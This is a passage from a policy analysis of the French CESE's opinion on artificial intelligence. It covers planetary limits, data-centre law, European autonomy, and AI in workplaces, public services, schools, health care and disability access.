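The Environment and Nature group's other, more fundamental complaint was that the opinion gave no means of keeping to the planetary limits. *L'intégration des limites planétaires dans les décisions publiques et privées* (Donge and Meyer, 2026), a study the CESE published in April 2026, largely supports this complaint. It examined how governments and companies apply the limits in practice. Erik Meyer had been a rapporteur of the AI opinion, and Caroline Donge belongs to the Environment and Nature group.

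The limits apply to the planet as a whole, and humanity has already crossed seven of the nine. Applying a limit to a region, an industry or a data centre means measuring the pressure that entity exerts, working out its fair share of the global limit and comparing the two. Data on the pressure are often missing. The fair share depends on a political choice, because a share based on population differs from one based on land area or past development. Donge and Meyer conclude that the method is still to be defined.

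A country's result also depends on whether it counts what it produces or what it consumes. Belgium is within its share of the limit for phosphorus if it counts only its own production, but its consumption is twelve times too high. AI raises the same difficulty, because the CESE's framework gives no way to decide whether a data centre near Paris that serves customers in Germany uses up France's share or Germany's.

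According to Donge and Meyer, no public institution at any level has a legal framework that covers all nine limits. Climate policy is the most advanced, but France has regularly exceeded its own carbon budgets, especially for buildings and transport, and nobody faces a penalty. This weakens recommendation 6, one of the two that looked operable. The CESE wants the next national low-carbon strategy to include a path for cutting AI's emissions, but it doesn't say how fast they should fall, and a budget for AI would be added to carbon budgets that France already exceeds. The strategy was still a draft on 19 February 2026, when the Conseil national de la transition écologique (2026), an advisory council, gave its opinion on it.

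The rest of recommendation 6 ranges from choosing digital uses democratically to lowering video resolution. The latter seems unlikely to keep anyone within a planetary limit.

Limits on freshwater use are easier to apply. A study of the area around Saint-Étienne classed taking more than 25% of a river's low-season flow as a zone of uncertainty and taking more than 55% as dangerous. In dry periods, drinking water alone took 39%. A prefect could use such figures to refuse a water-cooled data centre in a dry river basin. The objection is right about the opinion, which contains no such thresholds, but it goes too far if it means that nobody can apply any of the limits.

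Donge and Meyer also point to taxes and to conditions on public aid. Companies in France receive €260 billion a year in such aid, including state-guaranteed loans and deferred contributions. The AI opinion could have answered much of the criticism by proposing that data centres get tax reductions or faster permits only if they keep their water use below a set level.

### French law on data centres

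Parliament has meanwhile made data centres easier to build, an idea that predates both CESE opinions on AI. A government bill of April 2024 would have let a large data centre become a "project of major national interest" if it was particularly important for the ecological transition, the digital transition or national sovereignty (Landot Avocats, 2024). Since any one of these was enough, a data centre could qualify without any ecological benefit.

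La Quadrature du Net (2025) drafted an amendment to delete the article, arguing that the status simplifies environmental permits and that the text put no limit on the growth of data centres. The Senate nevertheless adopted the final text on 15 April 2026, the day after the CESE adopted its study of the planetary limits. According to Gossement's *Centres de données (data centers)* (2026), Article 35 of the resulting law, dated 26 May 2026, contains several provisions on data centre permits. The Ministère de la Transition écologique explains that Article 35 extends the special status to more projects and allows them exemptions from local planning rules.

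The status speeds up procedures but leaves local elected officials fewer ways to intervene, according to *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), a report from EGE, a Paris school of economic intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the CESE's condition that citizens should be able to refuse infrastructure.

A bill closer to the CESE's wishes failed. It covered where data centres are built, how much water they use and how their heat is reused. The economic affairs committee of the Sénat rejected it on 25 February 2026 on the grounds that existing rules already covered most of this. The committee had a point, since operators of all but small data centres have had to report their energy and water use to a European database since 2024, though the public sees only totals. But its argument is weak where the existing rules still await a decree. The committee's own report acknowledges that a decree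 on the environmental footprint of digital technology was still missing, and the committee wanted the government to finish it.

The government lists environmental conduct among its four lines of work on data centres, alongside grid connections, relations with local authorities and a sovereign supply chain (Ministère de l'Économie, 2026). In the same press release, minister Roland Lescure welcomed investors and promised them land and simpler procedures. The CESE had counted more than 300 data centres in France, and by October 2026 there were over 350, according to an ADEME note cited in Batiactu's *Vers un changement d'échelle pour les data centers ?* (2026).

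### European autonomy and private interests

The recommendations on autonomy rest on the majority's earlier argument against a moratorium, which was that Europe needs its own technology to protect its values. The CESE noted that OpenAI would have a data centre with 100,000 specialised chips in 2025, compared with 24,000 in Europe's most powerful supercomputer. Yet it called complete independence an illusion and doubted that Europe could or should close the whole gap. It thought Europe should concentrate on protecting public interests, above all by keeping control of its strategic data.

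The CESE's five recommendations on the subject are more conventional than this reasoning. Recommendation 8 would revise the 2014 rules on public purchasing of digital goods and services to give priority to European suppliers and add environmental and social criteria. Under Recommendation 9, member states would put more money into breakthrough research in the EU budget that begins in 2028, and private investors would contribute. The CESE compares the European Innovation Council, which has €1.4 billion and makes applicants wait about 240 days, with American agencies that have more than €7 billion. Recommendation 10 would harmonise business law so that a growing company doesn't face different rules in each country.

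In Recommendation 11, the CESE asks the AI Office and France's future AI authority to use competition law against dominant companies, in particular the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. The aim is reasonable, but the request is directed at the wrong bodies, because the Commission as a whole enforces that law and a national AI authority has no power to do so. The CESE concedes that nobody had yet proved openly abusive practices in the AI market. Recommendation 12, on training and keeping skilled people, includes better status for researchers, more diverse teams and updated pay benchmarks.

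Environment and Nature accused these recommendations of passing on private interest groups' proposals under the guise of protecting everyone's rights and safety. Some evidence supports this. The opinion cites three publications, including a map of French AI start-ups, by France Digitale, the start-up lobby that employed Tordeux Bitker. Start-ups and their investors would gain directly from European preference, research money and a single set of company rules.

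The same ideas had other sources, though. Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi had both called for common business rules in their 2024 reports on Europe's economy, and the CESE had argued for strategic autonomy in 2022. The opinion also doesn't read like a general list of industry demands. The CESE had asked for more studies before any data centres are built, whereas *Nos propositions pour accélérer concrètement l’installation d’infrastructures numériques en France* (2026), from the digital industry's association AFNUM, asks for easier access to major-project status for them.

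The social and environmental conditions are the better test, and they vary widely. Recommendation 10 strictly requires that harmonisation not weaken social protection, workers' rights or environmental law. Recommendation 8 would put environmental and social criteria in the same purchasing rules as the European preference, so a buyer would have to apply both. Recommendation 12 only mentions support for innovations that take such limits into account, and recommendation 9, which concerns the most money, has no condition. The charge is fair for research funding and rather unfair for business law. The CESE also never discusses what European preference might cost a hospital or town hall that has to buy a more expensive or less capable system. The public would bear those costs, while the suppliers would gain.

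The EU was already moving towards some of what the CESE wanted, and the steps it took are not evidence that it acted on the CESE's advice. In July 2024, six months before the opinion, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised a European preference in public purchasing for strategic sectors. In July 2025 the Commission proposed €175 billion for its main research programme from 2028 to 2034, up from about €95 billion in the current period.

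The same caution applies to the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries signed a non-binding declaration in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. France also helped to launch a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI and a foundation, Current AI, with an initial $400 million for AI in the public interest. In a footnote, the CESE had suggested that the Summit could call for a foundation to produce open-source AI components and databases. Current AI closely resembles this proposal, but the opinion came out less than four weeks before the Summit, which was too little time to raise $400 million in response.

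The Summit's largest results were financial. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, much of it for data centres, including €30 to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian fund Brookfield. Von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. Foreign investment in French data centres reached $69 billion in 2025, according to *Plan DATA CENTERS* (2026), a campaign document from Nous Président ! for the left-wing politician François Ruffin. Ruffin complains that the state asks for nothing in return.

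Investment on this scale brings computing power to France, but not necessarily autonomy. EGE points out that a data centre on French soil guarantees little autonomy if its operator, capital and technology are foreign. It recommends that the state distinguish in its laws between sovereign infrastructure and ordinary inward investment. The state could have used the major-project status to make this distinction. *Data centers en France* (Kloetzli, 2026) cites a European Commission report forecasting that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will run 65% of Europe's data centres by 2028.

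## Recommendations on work, public services, education, health and disability

The other 20 recommendations cover the places where most people in France come across AI, such as workplaces, public offices, schools and hospitals. They are even harder to put into practice than the first 12. None has a date, although recommendations 13, 17 and 19 each set a duty that applies when an employer introduces an AI system.

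| Recommendation | Who must act | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 13. Caution before adoption | Not named | Impact studies involving staff |
| 14. Negotiating AI | Unions and employers' organisations | National cross-industry agreement |
| 15. Working conditions | Not named | Employers' risk registers |
| 16. Managing change | Not named | Deployment timetables |
| 17. Training at work | Not named | Skills plans, longer training leave |
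| 18. Human skills | Companies | Mentoring |
| 19. Ethics | Companies | Charters |
| 20. Environment | Companies and the civil service | Footprint measurement |
| 21. Help for companies | Government and local authorities | None |
| 22. AI in public services | Not named | Existing transparency duties |
| 23. Non-digital access | Not named | A law |
| 24. Digital training for all ages | Not named | National training plan |
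| 25. School assessment | Not named | None |
| 26. Teacher training | Not named | School plans |
| 27. Pupil training | Not named | None |
| 28. Health workers' training | Not named | None |
| 29. Unbiased research | Not named | None |
| 30. Funding for medical AI | Public and private bodies | Shared funding |
| 31. Health data | Not named | Existing national programme |
| 32. Accessibility | Not named | Conditions on AI development |

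### What AI does to jobs

At the same session, the CESE (2025) adopted a second text on AI, an "analysis of controversies" on employment and work. Its summary tables form an annex to the opinion, and Meyer and Tordeux Bitker relied on the analysis for part of their chapter on jobs.

The forecasts in that chapter differ widely. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford concluded that automation could eliminate 47% of American jobs within two decades. The CESE writes that this did not happen, but the two decades do not end until 2033. Researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated in 2023 that AI could fully automate only 2.3% of jobs in the short term and would assist people in another 13%.

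The ILO team scored the tasks of 436 standard occupations by how well a system with GPT-4's abilities could do them. If nearly all of an occupation's tasks score highly, AI could replace the worker. If the average is low but a few tasks score highly, as with managers, the job is more likely to change. Clerical workers are by far the most exposed, with 24% of their tasks in the highest category, compared with 1% to 4% for other groups.

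On its website, the CESE gives much higher figures from the International Monetary Fund, which estimates that AI could replace people in 33% of jobs in advanced economies and help them in 27%. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because a job can be highly exposed without AI being able to do all of it. The ILO's figure is also probably too low, because current systems can do far more than GPT-4. The effects on employment remain uncertain. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 62* (2026) covers an April 2026 hearing of economists, and the hearing's title was still a question about whether anyone could anticipate these effects.

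The CESE is more confident about who is at risk. Women hold most of the exposed office jobs. New graduates are vulnerable too, according to the economist Antonin Bergeaud, because they usually start with simple, repetitive tasks that AI can take over. The CESE adds that people who never did those tasks may not know the job well enough to master the technology. This is one of its better arguments, but its recommendations on training don't address it. Even the mentoring in recommendation 18 is for AI experts to teach other workers, rather than for experienced workers to teach beginners.

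AI can also make the remaining work better or worse. Doctors told the economy ministry that they save an hour and a half a day when software writes up their consultations and letters. The national railway warned the commission that suppliers promise too much, because a developer who codes faster still spends part of the day on other things. Citing a 2022 paper by Ferguson and colleagues, the CESE says AI can damage work, for instance through lost skills, closer surveillance and a faster pace. It adds that automation has so far moved relatively few people into less arduous and more skilled tasks.

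The union group UNSA thought the analysis of controversies could have been a separate recommendation, and regretted that the commission had diluted it across several.

### Bargaining over AI

The CESE mostly proposes negotiation. Under recommendation 13, employers would carry out impact studies and involve workers or their representatives before adopting an AI system. In recommendation 14, the CESE asks unions and employers' organisations to negotiate a national cross-industry agreement, which individual industries and companies would then adapt. Under this agreement, workers would help design the systems, and discussion would continue after deployment.

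Recommendation 15 would have employers record AI risks in the occupational risk register that every employer must already keep. Labour inspectors can ask to see this register, so the recommendation is perhaps the easiest of the 20 to apply. Recommendation 17 would extend the compulsory training leave of elected staff representatives to cover AI in firms with at least 300 employees. The CESE doesn't say by how many days, or why the extension wouldn't apply to smaller firms.

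The rest of the group is weaker. Recommendation 16 gives ten pieces of management advice, such as training people adequately and communicating often. To justify it, the opinion treats workers' reluctance as resistance that slows adoption, which fits badly with asking them beforehand whether to adopt a system at all. Recommendation 19 includes a prior assessment with staff, but only as a promise in companies' ethics charters. Recommendation 20 repeats the call for frugal AI, and recommendation 21 is for the authorities to help companies of all sizes adopt AI. In 2024 only 13% of small and medium-sized firms used AI, up from 5% a year earlier.

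The CGT doubted there was any real will to apply these ideas in companies and pointed to the tax administration, where it said AI had arrived without social dialogue and made working conditions worse. It also wanted the ILO to adopt an international standard on AI at work. The employers' group agreed that social dialogue was essential but thought the tools for it already existed, citing usage charters, information for the works council, and compulsory bargaining on working conditions or on jobs and skills.

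French law requires employers with 50 or more employees to consult the works council before introducing new technology, not just inform it, although the council can't veto the technology. According to the law firm CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA*, courts have tended to side with the councils on whether the employer must consult, but have been less consistent about the council's right to appoint an expert. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend AI tools it was already piloting until it had finished consulting. The same court clarified the duty again in January 2026, in an order that CMS discusses under the heading that effects matter more than technology. If other courts follow, an employer could not avoid consultation by calling a tool ordinary software.

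*Emerging innovation but little systematic progress* (2025), a chapter on France in a European study, found that few collective agreements deal explicitly with AI. Those that do usually place it under data protection, skills or discrimination and create no specific rights.

The employers are right that the tools exist, and the CGT's *L'IA au travail* (2024) explains them to workers in 16 questions. But the CGT has the better argument about whether companies use them willingly, because works councils would not need to go to court if companies always did.

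Some groundwork for a national agreement exists. *Pour un dialogue social au service des bons usages de l’IA* (2024), published by Dial-IA, a project that the opinion cites, called for social dialogue on AI in companies and public administrations. Anact (2025), the public agency for working conditions, describes the project as an organisational experiment led by unions. It is unclear whether unions and employers' organisations have opened talks on a cross-industry agreement.

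In the civil service, which recommendation 14 also covers, talks on a framework agreement began on 18 June 2026. Two days earlier, according to the CGT's *Déclaration liminaire* (2026), the government had presented its AI plan for public services, announced that all state employees would get several tools, and started some deployments. The union objected that rolling out AI before negotiating was not social dialogue. The objection was right by the standard of recommendation 13, which puts consultation before adoption.

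CFDT Fonction publique (2026) had written to the minister, David Amiel, to ask for more time and a wider agenda. It wanted the talks to build on a 2022 European framework agreement on digitalisation, which has a chapter on AI and provides for national versions.

### AI in public services

Under Recommendation 22, AI must improve both the public service and the working conditions of the staff who provide it. Administrations must also fulfil their duties of transparency and explanation in practice when a system carries out the law, when people cannot avoid it, or when it leads to decisions about individuals.

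The tax administration offers an example of how the first condition would work. It uses AI to search aerial photographs for undeclared buildings and swimming pools, and presents this as a matter of fairness between taxpayers. Two representatives of the union Solidaires Finances publiques told the commission that the software could not tell a pool from a blue tarpaulin. They said these mistakes led to unjustified tax bills and on-site checks, and that nobody had consulted the staff.

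Since the CESE requires both improvements, extra revenue could not make up for worse working conditions. This requirement is clearer than the CESE's general framework, which does not settle such conflicts. Other tools would probably meet this requirement, including one that summarises parliamentary amendments for overworked officials and Albert, which helps staff at France Services, a network of local public service offices, find the right rule. However, the CESE does not make anyone responsible for checking whether tools meet the requirement.

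Taken strictly, the second condition of recommendation 22 rules out generative AI for deciding a person's tax or benefits, though the CESE doesn't spell this out. French law already obliges administrations to list the algorithms they use and publish the rules, and anyone subject to an individual decision should be able to get an explanation. But the CESE accepts that language models can't currently retrace how they arrived at an answer.

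The CESE's main example, Parcoursup, is less apt. Since 2018, people have had to apply for the first year of higher education through this platform. A 2023 Senate report criticised its opacity. In April 2020, France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, held that universities and colleges must publish the criteria they used to examine applications and say how far they relied on algorithms. They can do so after the selection, because the law protects the secrecy of the teaching teams' deliberations.

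Much of the opacity therefore comes from a legal rule and from the way each institution ranks its applicants. An unpublished spreadsheet formula is as opaque as a neural network, but publishing it is much easier than explaining a language model. The AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems will also cover admissions.

### The right to non-digital access

About 16 million people in France, or 31.5% of the population, feel at least partly cut off from digital technology, and around 4.5 million adults do not use the internet. The problem also affects one in five people under 25. It was growing before ChatGPT, as the share of people who were not at ease with digital tools rose from 18.3% in 2019 to 22.9% in 2022.

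Recommendation 23 would guarantee human help and reception as an alternative to every online public service, and make non-digital access a legal right. It is among the most concrete of the 20 because parliament could vote on it. The CESE doesn't estimate the cost of the staff, though that cost is the most likely reason for a government to refuse.

When the CESE voted, people had only partial protection. In June 2022 the Conseil d'État ruled that the state could make an online procedure compulsory only if users kept normal access to the service. For residence permits, it required the state to help applicants and to offer another way to apply if the online procedure still failed them. Because people must contest each procedure separately under such a ruling, a general right would add considerable protection.

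In a congress text, the civil servants' union FO Fonctionnaires cited the CESE on AI in public services and argued that digital technology should not completely replace paper, for reasons of staff health and continuity of service. The continuity argument is a useful addition to the CESE's case, because when the website is down, a paper procedure also helps people who are comfortable online.

Recommendation 24, on digital and AI training at every age, doesn't ask the government to drop its planned cut to digital advisers, which is the most pressing issue. The state had recruited and trained 4,000 advisers to help people near their homes, and the CESE reports that the draft budget for 2025 would have reduced them to 1,500. The recommendation is to add AI to the training of digital advisers, social workers and reception staff. The sociologist Philippe Archias had warned the commission that social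 workers already lack the time to teach people how to fill in forms and often do it for them.

### Schools

In a survey in the Nouvelle-Aquitaine region, more than 90% of first-year *lycée* pupils, aged about 15, had used generative AI for homework. The CESE contrasts this with a survey of higher-education teachers, only 8% of whom use it regularly, which is weak evidence about *lycée* teachers.

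The case for training teachers is still strong. The education ministry's national training programme for 2024–2025 mentioned AI only in connection with one conference, and the main course available was online and lasted three hours. The ministry had also paid for five AI tools to teach French and mathematics in primary schools, but in mid-2024 fewer than 46,000 licences were in use across all five.

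Recommendations 25 to 27 call for new forms of assessment, more collective learning, and AI training for teachers, pupils and the public. The preceding pages contain the CESE's better ideas. It wants to require everyone, not only pupils, to declare content made with AI. It suggests adding AI to Pix, a digital skills test that is compulsory at the end of *collège*, when pupils are about 15. It also thinks teachers should give more credit for research, drafts and false starts than for the finished text, so that pupils can answer without AI by the end. Teachers could apply this last idea immediately, whereas the recommendation to "rethink assessment" doesn't explain how to begin.

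The ministry published a framework for AI in schools in June 2025. Pupils may use generative AI in class from about age 13, under supervision, and using it for homework without permission counts as cheating. The ministry also introduced AI training through Pix, much as the CESE had suggested, but it had announced its plans within weeks of the opinion, so it may well have had the idea already.

### Health

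The CESE is most enthusiastic about AI in medicine. It reports that AI cuts the time it takes to read X-rays for fractures by 35% and the time injured patients spend in emergency departments by 70 minutes. These figures come from a consultant for Gleamer, which sells such software. Benjamin Besse, a cancer specialist at the Gustave Roussy institute, described a system that fills in a patient's research record in 90 seconds, a task that takes a doctor an hour and a half. Their results differed in 7% of cases, and the doctor was wrong in eight out of ten of those.

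The CESE also warns that doctors may trust a machine too much and that predictive medicine may find diseases that would never have harmed the patient. This already happens with 30% to 50% of the prostate cancers that screening detects.

Recommendation 28, on training, addresses a clear demand. In a survey of 1,700 health workers by the company PulseLife, 53% used AI in their daily practice but only 6.6% had received specific training. The Haute Autorité de santé, which assesses the quality of care, published short guidance on generative AI for health workers in October 2025, which helps but is not a training programme.

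Recommendation 29, a single sentence, asks that research programmes be free of sexist bias. As an example, the CESE reports that some Spanish hospitals began using AI in 2014 to predict whether a donated liver would suit a patient, and that two years later doctors realised no woman had received one. The algorithm had learned from studies with few women and had missed differences between the sexes in the relevant biological markers.

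The mechanism is plausible, but the CESE doesn't name the hospital and cites only a newsletter, *Les Glorieuses*, and a book on women's health. A result this extreme needs a medical source. The story also concerns software in use rather than research. Requiring manufacturers to publish separate error rates for women and men would address it more directly.

In recommendation 30, the CESE proposes that public and private bodies share the funding of medical AI so that every region benefits. It doesn't set an amount or say who would contribute what. Its own hearings showed that radiology practices were paying for imaging software with no real compensation from the national health insurance system. A reimbursement rate, perhaps higher in areas short of doctors, would have been an obvious and more practical solution.

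In Recommendation 31, the CESE supports the existing national programme for sharing health records. It quotes the programme's target of 250 million documents exchanged by 2023 but does not say whether the programme had met it. It leaves the wider questions about health data to a separate opinion on digital health, which its social affairs and health commission was preparing at the time.

### Disability

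Jérémie Boroy, a CESE member who chairs the national advisory council of disabled people, told the commission that disability results from an impairment combined with surroundings that don't allow for it. Society should make those surroundings accessible first, and offer individual aids where it can't. A town hall that offers an app for avoiding obstacles, for example, still has to repair the pavement. AI is good at providing individual aids. It can transcribe speech for deaf people, describe images for blind people and give a voice back to people who have lost theirs. But these aids can be expensive, and disabled people are more likely to be poor or out of work. Some disabled people also don't want them.

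In recommendation 32 the CESE therefore wants accessibility to be a condition of every AI development programme. The principle is sound, but its legal basis is unsuitable. The CESE relies on "reasonable accommodation", a rule in a 2000 European directive that requires employers to adapt a job to a particular disabled person unless the burden is disproportionate. This is an individual remedy, whereas Boroy argued that general accessibility should come first. The European Accessibility Act of 2019 would have been a better model because it sets requirements for products and services before anyone has to ask. Since June 2025 it has applied to computers, e-books, online shops and consumer banking, among other things.
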